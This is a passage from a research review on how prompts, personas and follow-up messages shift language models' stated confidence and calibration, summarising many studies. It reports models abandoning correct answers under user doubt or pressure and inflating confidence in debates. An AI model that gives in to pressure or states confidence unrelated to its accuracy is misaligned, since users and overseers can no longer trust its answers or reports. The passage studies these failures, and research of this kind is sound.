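Zhang and colleagues call the effect inflation mainly because the correlation between stated confidence and answer-token probability fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Their lossy-channel interpretation is one explanation for the drop, since scores clustered toward 10 can vary less between questions.

But answer-token probability may have changed too, because the model computes it from a prompt that now includes the remark. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this signal depends on the surrounding text. They had five open instruction-tuned models answer questions from four datasets, giving a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held the guess and its stated confidence fixed and measured the token probability of the same guess after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after a bare question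 and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the guess.

The prompt changed how token probability ranked the answers, as well as its level. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence, which stayed fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt.

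Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one step at a time to find out which part mattered. Moving the marker "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply shifted the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.031 on average. Replacing the bare question with an instruction to give only a short answer had a much larger effect, shifting it by 0.175. This finding concerns token probability and how it compares with stated confidence, and does not show that instructions change stated confidence itself.

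Kim and Kang varied instructions but did not test praise or criticism, so such remarks may have a much smaller effect on token probability. Still, Zhang and colleagues do not report average token probability when their remarks are added, so the fall in correlation could come from the stated scores, the internal signal or both. This makes it weaker evidence of inflation than it first appears.

### Asking for true probabilities

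Zhang and colleagues tried asking for honest numbers by telling the model to make sure its confidence reflected "the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits", meaning the probabilities the network computes for its next token. Neither average confidence (p = 0.79) nor the correlation (p = 0.23) changed significantly, and the correlation moved slightly in the wrong direction. The model has no obvious way to look up these probabilities.

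*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about medical images. No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration across models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most variations on the request for a confidence score did no better than the plain request, and many did worse. The exception was top-K prompts, which ask for several candidate answers and a probability for each, so the favoured answer has to share probability with the alternatives.

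The October 2026 case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. In one item, the style of the text suggested an age different from the author's. The models with the largest errors on this item reported 73% to 88% confidence. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The study suggests that prompting can activate calibration a model already has but cannot create it. That fits the failures above, although the task is narrow and much of the argument depends on one unusual item.

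Tuning a prompt on questions with known answers can improve calibration. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), an optimiser model revises a prompt after receiving feedback on the answers and on how well stated confidence matched correctness. The method improved task performance and calibration more consistently than GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser that also received calibration feedback. GEPA also improved both on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. But with GPT-5-mini as the optimiser, confidence feedback brought no gain on a mathematics benchmark and slightly hurt performance on another task. Unlike the instruction "report your true probabilities", a tuned prompt reflects how often the model was wrong on earlier questions.

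### Expert, layman and demographic roles

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced lawyer or a physics professor. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how roles affect confidence in Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level, in sets of ten. One prompt told the model to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. A separate prompt asked it to estimate how many of the ten questions a person in that role could answer. For comparison, each model also answered the questions and estimated its score without a role.

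They measured what psychologists call overplacement, an inflated belief about how someone ranks relative to others. Here it is the gap between confidence and accuracy for the role, minus the same gap for the model itself:

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert role and negative scores for the layman. Accuracy stayed about the same whichever role the prompt assigned, so the difference came almost entirely from the confidence estimates. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas can easily inflate models' confidence.

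This conclusion is too strong because of how the confidence prompt was worded. The prompt described a person called A as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. The model was therefore predicting an imaginary person's score, not rating its own answers, and it is sensible to predict a higher score for an expert than for a layman. The predictions do not match accuracy because a model answering as a layman still answers about as well as it can. This suggests that it plays the role badly, rather than that it has become more or less sure of itself.

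Xu and colleagues' experiment on demographic roles comes closer to testing stated confidence. Its prompts gave the model the role directly ("You are a...") and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every role, with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates in female roles than in male or non-binary ones. The paper is inconsistent on race. Its introduction describes Asian personas as the most confident, but its results show Llama being more underconfident in those personas. Either way, these roles lowered confidence, so assigning a persona does not always inflate it.

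Accuracy may also be less stable than Xu and colleagues found. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU. The loss was larger in models optimised more heavily to follow system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The same models gained more from personas on safety tests. A detailed "safety monitor" persona improved results on a benchmark of attempts to bypass safeguards by 17.7%, against 8.9% for the shortest version. An expert role that raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy would cause more inflation than the confidence figures alone suggest. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and their results don't establish that both changes occur together.

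*Label Over Logic?* (2026) also provides some evidence from newer commercial models. Three models judged whether comments contained a fallacy and rated their confidence under three kinds of prompt: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an expert prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave higher ratings with step-by-step reasoning than with either of the other prompts, especially for comments that did contain a fallacy. Reasoning step by step can improve an answer, and when it does, a higher rating is partly justified. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave consistently high ratings under all three prompts. Labels indicating the source of a comment made no significant difference to confidence in any model.

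### Asking for confidence without the answer

Xu and colleagues also propose a remedy they call answer-free confidence estimation. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks only how many it can answer correctly, and a separate prompt collects the answers. The researchers compared this with more common ways of asking for confidence, including the top-K prompt.

| What the prompt asks for | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
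|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence score | 0.270 | 0.332 | 0.232 |
| Several guesses with a probability for each | 0.172 | 0.163 | 0.217 |
| Ten answers and an estimate of how many are right | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.179 |
| An estimate for ten questions, without answers | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.132 |

The figures are ECEs averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level. They differ from the averages that Xu and colleagues print, which swap the values for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. The swap also affects one of their main claims, that the method reduces GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% compared with the ordinary prompt. The 58.4% reduction is Claude 3's, and GPT-4o's is about 43%.

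The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both prompts present ten questions and ask for a single estimate. Leaving out the answers reduced ECE by 64% in Claude, 41% in Llama and 26% in GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that producing answers dominates the model's processing, so it falls back on a typical confidence score regardless of difficulty. Ownership bias is another possible explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own turn, and a model that gives no answers has none of its own to favour.

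The method seems to work mainly by lowering confidence, which helps only where the model was overconfident. On college biology, where Llama answered 90% of questions correctly, its ECE rose from 0.014 with the ordinary prompt to 0.171 without answers, and Claude's rose from 0.042 to 0.171. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence on average with the ordinary prompt and was right 31% of the time. Without answers, it stated 25% and was right 36% of the time. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for that second result, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.11. The improvement is still large, since the gap with the ordinary prompt was 0.56.

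An estimate for ten questions also does not show which answers to check, so it could help someone decide whether to rely on the batch but not whether to trust a particular answer.

### Example scores and scales

Prompts that ask for confidence often include a sample reply to show the format, and the score in that sample affects the scores the model reports. Zhang and colleagues tested many sample scores on three tasks with models from three families. For base models they varied the scores in two worked examples, and for instruction-tuned models they varied a single sample score from 1 to 10. A very high sample score pushed reported scores toward the top of the scale, often to between 8 and 10, and left little variation between questions. Giving both examples the same score also narrowed the range. Accuracy and correlation tended to be best when the two scores were close but different.

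Zhang and colleagues settled on example scores of 5 and 6 for one base-model prompt, 4 and 5 for the other, and 2 for instruction-tuned models. Even with these modest examples, average stated confidence before any praise or criticism was 8.43. The example scores also affected how well the models performed the tasks, so a change in stated confidence between two example scores is not necessarily inflation.

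Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a confidence score had little effect on the answers. Accuracy was the same without the request. In base models, average answer-token probability was slightly lower with the request (0.569 or 0.596, depending on the prompt) than without it (0.617). Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change.

The response scale also affects stated confidence. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models given a scale from 0 to 100 cluster on a few round numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 produces more informative scores. When the researchers limited the scale to 60 to 100, the scores stayed clustered near the top. Because that scale also rules out low scores, a developer who used it would get high confidence reports for both easy and hard questions, even with no encouragement in the prompt.

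### Rewording the question

Xia and colleagues tested ten wordings of the instruction to answer, all with the same meaning, and left the question itself unchanged. They measured the robustness of stated confidence as 1 minus its average standard deviation across wordings. Averaged over their 11 models, robustness was 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, so the typical spread was only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

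Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found larger changes when they reworded the request for confidence itself. They used equivalent prompts to ask two model families about the same answers to 100 trivia questions. Individual scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so wording alone would change whether a system using that threshold sent them to a human reviewer. Because these averages don't separate rises from falls, they show that stated confidence is unstable but not that any wording inflates it.

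Rewording also does little to remove a model's overconfidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), instruction-tuned models answered between 16% and 29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Every model remained overconfident when a reworded question asked for confidence on a percentage scale, and the measures shifted by less than 0.10 for four of the five.

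*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) reports a small rewording test on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 100 factual questions. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany its answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, or 0.84 and 0.86 with web search. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable, but the correlations would be the same if the second wording had raised every score by 0.1. The two wordings are also almost identical, and neither hints at a preferred answer.

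In Kale's main experiment, giving the models a web search tool had a larger effect, with no change to the wording. On 783 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, and its ECE from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence, but that can be only part of the explanation if the ECE covers all 783 questions. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, so GPT-5 must have been underconfident on some answers to have an ECE of 0.17.

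The wording of the answer can affect stated confidence as much as the wording of the question. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and had the models write only a probability. On TriviaQA, which accepts several forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. They gave a correct answer in its standard form only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two figures do not cover the same questions, but they suggest that the form of a correct answer can affect confidence about twice as much as whether the answer is correct. Familiarity may explain this, because the standard form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time and the alternative only 18%.

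### Encouragement that raised accuracy

Encouragement can also change how well a model performs, and in one informal test it did so without a matching rise in stated confidence. An independent researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to solve twelve multiplication problems by hand, with numbers from three to fourteen digits long, and to state its confidence in each. Without encouragement, the model solved four. Its stated confidence fell from 92% on the easiest problem to 3% on the seven-digit one, and it gave up on the rest as practically impossible.

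The researcher then added encouragement and demands in stages. "Don't doubt yourself" left the score at four. Telling the model that another instance of it had solved all twelve problems raised the score to six or seven, and also demanding checking and full effort raised it to eleven. When the prompt also required it to attempt every problem and solve each by two methods that had to agree, the model got all twelve right. Its stated confidence on the six hardest problems still stayed below 1%.

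Accuracy rose by 67 percentage points while stated confidence on the hardest problems barely moved, which is the reverse of the usual worry about inflation. Most of the gain probably came from effort, since the model had been stopping early and the later prompts required it to continue and check its work. The claim about another instance is a less clear case because, if true, it is evidence that the task is possible and would justify some increase in confidence. General reassurance provides no such evidence, and it made no difference.

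In the same test, the model estimated a 0.1% chance of multiplying two nine-digit numbers correctly when the researcher asked only for an estimate, and between 15% and 25% when the prompt also required it to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues also got lower confidence when they left out the answers, which corrected overconfidence on hard questions. Here, though, the lower estimate was less accurate, because the model could solve the problem when a prompt made it try.

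The test is very small and covers one kind of task. The researcher ran each condition four times in an ordinary chat interface, discarded the outlier and averaged the other three. Choosing which run to discard could have shifted the results. The researcher reports similar patterns in GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but those models often gave correct answers to the hardest problems without showing any steps, and the researcher could not rule out that they had run code.

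## What repeated reprompting does to confidence

Praise or a persona in an opening prompt takes effect before the model has answered, whereas the model processes a follow-up message together with its earlier answer. Reprompting could therefore change stated confidence through the user's words or through the growing amount of the model's own text in the transcript.

Follow-ups come in four kinds. After the model in the supplier contracts example gives its list, the user might ask again ("Which ones, briefly?"), agree ("Yes, that's right"), express doubt without giving a reason ("Are you sure?"), or offer a rival answer or argument ("Doesn't the Oslo contract allow early termination too?"). Only the Oslo question gives the model something specific to check. Agreement or doubt from a user who knew the answer would still be evidence, but researchers usually send these messages whether the model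 was right or wrong, so in those experiments the messages carry no information about correctness.

### Messages with and without an answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared all four kinds of follow-up on the same questions. After the model answered a short factual question, Tran continued the same conversation with different second messages, so any difference between the continuations came from the message. In each message, the user asked again, agreed or objected, and sometimes also gave an answer, either the correct one or a plausible wrong one.

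The most complete results come from Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. The model answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly before any follow-up. Stated confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again, and keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −0.10 |
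| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% | −0.01 |
| Agree | 2 | 8 | 56.5% | −0.10 |
| Agree emphatically, repeating the model's answer | 0 | 2 | 58.5% | −0.06 |
| Object without offering another answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% | −0.16 |
| State a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% | −0.14 |
| Object and state a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −0.17 |
| State the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% | −0.08 |
| Object and state the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −0.15 |

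The model corrected its errors mainly when the message contained the correct answer. Stating that answer fixed 57 of the 81 errors, and adding an objection raised this only to 65. Asking again or agreeing fixed four at most. An objection without an answer made the model abandon 71 correct answers and fix 12 wrong ones, which Tran compares to adding randomness. The pattern held with 27 everyday rewordings of the messages and on other open models. Across twelve selected combinations of model and dataset, stating the correct answer fixed 48 to 116 errors per 200 questions, and asking again fixed 0 to 11.

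After further requests to answer again, the model had fixed only three of the 81 errors by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. When the user allowed the model to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had got wrong but also on 62% of those it had got right. Tran ran two preregistered replications with four models and set 15% as the repair rate that would count against the finding. The rate stayed below 15% for every message that didn't supply an answer. A larger rerun ruled out a true rate of 15% for asking again, a fresh chat and abstention, but could not quite do so in one model for a message in which the user offered no answer at all.

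Quoting evidence from documents had a similar effect to the user supplying an answer. When the follow-up quoted a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer, the four models fixed 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. Sentences without the answer led the models to fix 2% to 12% of these errors and to abandon 22% to 70% of the answers they had previously got right.

These results make asking again a useful test for inflation, because it hardly changes accuracy and almost any rise in stated confidence afterward is therefore unjustified. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all nine messages, including those that expressed agreement or gave the correct answer. In a preregistered pilot, Tran had predicted that confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17.

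The wording of a reprompt seems to affect stated confidence more than the extra turn does, although Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns. Both ways of asking again add one turn, but "Again, briefly" lowered stated confidence by only 0.01, while the version that mentioned that the model might have been wrong lowered it by 0.10.

The model was also unusual in starting out underconfident. On the 195 questions with usable scores before and after a user argued for a wrong answer, it began with an average stated confidence of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.59. Other models did not show the same fall in confidence. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the main messages. The 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident after agreement, by 0.013 and 0.044. Llama-3-8B's scores were unusable because they clustered at zero.

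### Four signals from the same conversations

For the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations, Tran also measured three forms of internal confidence: P(True), an activation probe and sequence likelihood. Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens of its answer:

$$\text{likelihood} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\Bigr)$$

Tran trained the probe on the model's first answers, then froze it and applied it to later turns. The table shows the average change from the first turn to the second, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

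| Second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agree | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Object and state a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Object and state the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Asking again lowered stated confidence and raised sequence likelihood, although accuracy fell by 2.5 points. A likely reason for the rise is that the earlier answer is now in the transcript, and text that repeats something nearby is easy to predict. Repetition can thus inflate this internal signal while stated confidence falls, so likelihood is not a stable baseline for checking stated confidence in a long conversation.

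The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. When the user asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong, while P(True) hardly changed. When the user argued for a wrong answer and the model gave up a correct one, P(True) was 0.85 lower for the new answer than it had been for the old one. The drop is appropriate in one sense, since the new answer was wrong, but the model still gave that answer.

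Tran interprets the probe as tracking whichever answer the model keeps, true or not. The evidence for this is strong only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B. The first analysis tested the probe on questions from its training set, and the rise appeared in every model. On questions outside the training set, the change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B, negative in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and inconsistent in Qwen2.5-14B.

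Whether calibration seems to improve also depends on which confidence signal is measured. After the user argued for a wrong answer, ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375, ECE for sequence likelihood rose from 0.230 to 0.411, and ECE for P(True) stayed near 0.21. Despite the lower ECE, users still could not trust the stated confidence, which averaged 31 points below accuracy before the follow-up and 34 points below it afterwards.

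### Repetition without pressure

Commercial models might respond differently, and users often ask them for more detail without disputing anything. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model grows more confident as it builds on its own earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question and then received four requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Harshavardhan preregistered the prediction that stated confidence would rise over the five turns.

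Confidence fell by 0.032 in Claude (p = 0.029). It rose by 0.007 in GPT-5.2 and 0.001 in Gemini, but neither increase was statistically significant. The study had a pool of 150 questions but used only 15 per model in these conversations, five each on factual, technical and open-ended topics. Nearly all the change came from the open-ended questions, where average confidence over the five questions fell by 0.094 in Claude and rose by 0.026 in GPT-5.2.

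Not all of the requests were neutral either. Each conversation included one question about what the model was most and least confident about. Asking a model to name the weakest part of its answer could easily lower its next rating, especially on a topic open to dispute. Harshavardhan also derives the scores from this question. Since it does not ask for a number and appeared only once per conversation, it is unclear how the study obtained comparable scores for the first and fifth turns.

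The study's most striking figure is probably an artefact. For comparison, each model answered the same questions five times in separate fresh sessions. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 in the first session to 0.005 in the second and stayed there, which Harshavardhan interprets as a natural improvement in calibration that a continuing conversation suppresses. But fresh sessions share no history, so they are only repeated draws from the same model, and repetition cannot have caused the fall.

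Scoring is a more likely cause. The open-ended questions had no single correct answer, yet the study marked them right or wrong, and Claude's accuracy on them was close to zero. A model that is certain of all 15 answers has an ECE of 0.33 if the ten factual and technical answers are marked right and the five open-ended ones wrong, and an ECE of 0 if all 15 are marked right. Such a change in scoring would reproduce Gemini's figures almost exactly, though the paper does not report what changed between sessions. The same problem affects the reported rise in GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.355 to 0.629 over five turns. Its average stated confidence rose by only 0.007, so the rise in ECE must come almost entirely from answers marked wrong.

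*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that process images, includes a larger test of neutral repetition. Ten recent models answered questions about generated pictures and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the control condition, the next message only asked for a final answer in the same format. Average stated confidence changed by between −0.009 and +0.012, based on 361 to 667 questions per model. One neutral repetition therefore barely changed average stated confidence, even in models whose answers were unstable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, switched away from 12.8% of its correct answers, while its average confidence rose by 0.003.

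### Placebo hints

Adding turns could raise confidence even when they contain nothing new. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* with two guessing games, one about everyday objects (20Q) and one about cities (GUESS). Four open models received clues one at a time and gave a best guess after each. The researchers then replaced the latest clue with a placebo, an exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" answered "Yes", which lengthened the conversation without narrowing the possibilities.

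In the city game, P(True) rose after the placebo by an average of 5.6 points out of 100. It rose by 11.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6 in Qwen2.5-72B, but stayed level or fell in the other two models. In the object game, it fell by an average of 3.9 points. Since the placebo added no information in either game, these changes reflect the format of the conversation.

Stated confidence was less affected. Averaged over the four models, it fell by 1.9 points in the object game and by 0.1 in the city game when the prompt asked for a plain score. Of the 16 tests of stated confidence, with and without step-by-step reasoning, one showed a significant rise and two showed significant falls. The placebo is not entirely neutral, since "Yes" in reply to a question about a valid hint could be read as mild encouragement. Even so, extra turns alone seem to do little to inflate stated confidence.

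Changing how a conversation delivers its information had larger effects. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues put all the clues from the city game into one summary, accuracy barely changed, but Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence fell from 87 to 73 and the 70-billion-parameter version's rose from 81 to 88.

### Doubt without evidence

The question "Are you sure?" contains no argument, but users seldom ask it about answers they are happy with. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues let models answer and then asked them this question. According to Tran, the question made the models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

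Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, studied the effect of phrasing such a request differently. They tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, on 187 questions about causal judgement and 250 about logical validity. The table gives the share of causal questions on which each model changed its answer.

| Follow-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
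|---|---|---|---|
| "Please think again carefully" | 17% | 61% | 87% |
| The same, after explaining that the user always asks for a double-check | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| The longer version, sent after the model had rated its confidence | 2% | 33% | 1% |

Every model changed fewer answers when told that the request was routine. The remaining changes were often for the worse. After the short request, Mistral's accuracy on the causal questions fell from 68% to 45% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 70% to 60%, while GPT-4o's stayed about the same. On the logic questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Every question had only two possible answers, so a model that was mostly right at first and then changed almost all its answers was bound to get more of them wrong.

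Mistral almost never changed its answer if it had rated its confidence first. This fits Kumaran's suggestion that stated confidence reflects readiness to stand behind an answer, although the high score in the transcript might also have made a change of answer look inconsistent.

The same study contains a probable case of inflation. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 95 or more to 40% of its first answers on the causal questions and to 66% of its second answers, while its accuracy stayed at 67%. In GPT-4 Turbo, the share of these high scores rose from 78% to 84% while accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. In Mistral, the share fell from 86% to 78%. Pawitan and Holmes report these shares but not average scores, so the size of the rise in points is unknown. Many ratings could have moved from 90 to 95, or from 60 to 100.

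Questioning a model's answers can also lower the confidence it reports in its own abilities. *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Jackson, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models a psychological questionnaire about their ability to handle problems, scored from 10 to 40, then asked questions such as "Are you sure?" until the model said it was certain. In the sessions where scores changed, the average change was −1.3 points. Gemma 3 27B dropped from 21 to 10 after three such questions. The questionnaire measures general self-belief, which has no correct value to compare with, so it is unclear whether the lower scores were more accurate.

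### Rival answers

The main experiments by Jawaid and colleagues show that seeing rival answers changes models' answers a great deal but their reported confidence very little. In one experiment, each model gave an answer, a short justification and a confidence score for questions about 2,000 images. It then saw either the replies of three other models or three identical invented replies. The invented replies always contradicted the model, and they were correct whenever its own answer had been wrong.

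When shown unanimous invented replies, the models abandoned between 9.9% and 61.3% of their correct answers and fixed between 72% and 95% of their wrong ones, after subtracting the changes that also occurred in the control condition. Average stated confidence changed by at most 0.079 in any condition, and 24 of the 30 changes were below 0.03. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned the most correct answers, and its average confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951. In one example, a model that abandoned a correct answer reported 0.99 before and after, as did a model that kept it, so a user looking only at the scores could not have told that an answer had changed.

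Average confidence can stay level while individual scores move in opposite directions, and Jawaid and colleagues do not report scores for corrected and abandoned answers separately. A rise in confidence in this experiment also need not be inflation. The largest rise, from 0.684 to 0.763 in Claude Sonnet 5, came after the model saw real replies from other models. In that condition, Claude corrected 30.1% of its wrong answers and abandoned 9.8% of its right ones, so its accuracy improved unless it had initially answered more than about three-quarters of the questions correctly. Two of the ten models also gave incomplete scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave usable confidence scores both before and after reprompting on only about half of the questions.

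In a separate experiment in the same paper, the user pressed the models more directly by stating an answer, stating one with a reason, or only expressing doubt. The control-adjusted share of correct answers that models abandoned ranged from 6.2% to 72.8%. The results pool the three messages, so the effect of stating an answer can't be compared with that of only expressing doubt.

### Models that argue for a side

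The clearest rise in stated confidence across turns comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate each other on policy motions in three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing). After each speech, both debaters rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Each version of the experiment had 60 debates.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Total change |
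|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | +10.3 |
| Between copies of one model, told they were equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | +11.1 |
| The same, told the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | +7.1 |
| Between copies of one model, with each side's rating visible to the other | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | +10.7 |

Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the correct average rating is 50% in every round, whatever the quality of the speeches. Inflation can therefore be measured without deciding who won, and the whole rise in the average is inflation. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with ratings of at least 75%. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their opening ratings were correct on average and no debate ended with both sides above 75%, but the average still rose by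 7 points.

Part of the cause may be that each debater had seen more of its own speeches than its opponent's. It had seen two of its own and one of its opponent's after the rebuttal, and three against two after the closing speech. A careful forecaster would allow for the missing speech, but a model that weighs the arguments in front of it would lean toward its own side every time. The instructions also required the models to attack their opponent's claims and explain why their own case was stronger. Prasad and Nguyen used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and did not test whether the rise would continue beyond three rounds.

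### Why the direction differs

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in starting confidence. The three models in Harshavardhan's study stated 98% to 100% confidence on factual questions, so repetition had no room to raise it. In Pawitan and Holmes's logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a score of 100 every time. The debaters started at about 73, so their scores could rise. In the image experiment, the two largest rises came from Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, which had the lowest starting confidence. Finding no change near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence that a prompt does not inflate confidence.

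A floor can have the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.28 to 0.10 in Tran's experiment, which left little room for a further fall. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same dataset with persuasive follow-ups. ECE for stated confidence rose from 0.436 to 0.582, whereas in Tran's experiment it fell from 0.497 to 0.375. The studies used different persuasive messages and marked answers differently. They also asked for confidence in different ways, which can shift the whole scale. If the model was overconfident in one study and underconfident in the other, a fall in accuracy would widen the gap in the first and narrow it in the second.

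The effect of reprompting varies by model family, even when the messages are identical. Phi-4 became more confident while Qwen2.5-7B became less so, and on open-ended questions GPT-5.2's confidence rose slightly while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell. Harshavardhan suggests that some models have learned from human conversation to become more modest as they elaborate, and that others treat repetition as support for a claim. Nobody has tested this by comparing models that differ only in their training.

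The kind of task probably matters because it determines what the model writes between ratings. A factual answer changes little when repeated, but an open-ended answer grows, and the added text can be reasons or reservations. A debater writes several hundred words in favour of a conclusion before rating it, whereas a model that has just named the weakest part of its answer has written something against it. On this account, stated confidence depends on whether the model's recent text mostly supports or questions its answer. That would fit the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own turn. It would also explain why neutral repetition had so little effect, since a request for the final answer in the same format adds no arguments for or against it.

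The account remains a conjecture because none of these studies controlled what the model wrote between ratings. A direct test would have the model argue for an answer in one conversation and against the same answer to the same question in another, then compare the ratings. If accuracy stayed fixed, any difference in the ratings would come from the text the model had written.

All of these experiments concern answers, or beliefs about winning and ability. A user can press a model in the same way about the work it did, but researchers have studied this far less.

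### Calibrating confidence across turns

Two methods published in 2026 are meant to produce better confidence scores during a conversation by replacing the model's stated number with a measurement of its internal confidence.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose P(Sufficient), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether the information so far is enough to show that its answer is the only correct one. For P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is correct. In the city game, a model might guess Bogor after learning that the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The guess may be right, but several other cities still fit the clues, so P(Sufficient) should be low.

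To evaluate scores over conversations of different lengths, they group answers by how far the conversation has progressed and average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the B stages:

$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

With Llama-3.1-70B, P(Sufficient) reduced this error to 0.13 in the object game and 0.05 in the city game, compared with 0.68 and 0.80 for P(True) and 0.60 and 0.66 for stated confidence. P(Sufficient) also did better than the others on the placebo test. In the city game, its score for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 14.3 to 3.0 out of 100 after an empty hint, while P(True) stayed at 88.

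The gains depended on the model and the task. With Qwen2.5-72B in the object game, P(Sufficient) had an error of 0.46, higher than the 0.42 for P(True). On hard questions that had one definite answer from the start, P(Sufficient) was often no better than sampling several answers and counting how many agreed. Like ordinary ECE, InfoECE compares only averages, so it can be perfect for a score that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

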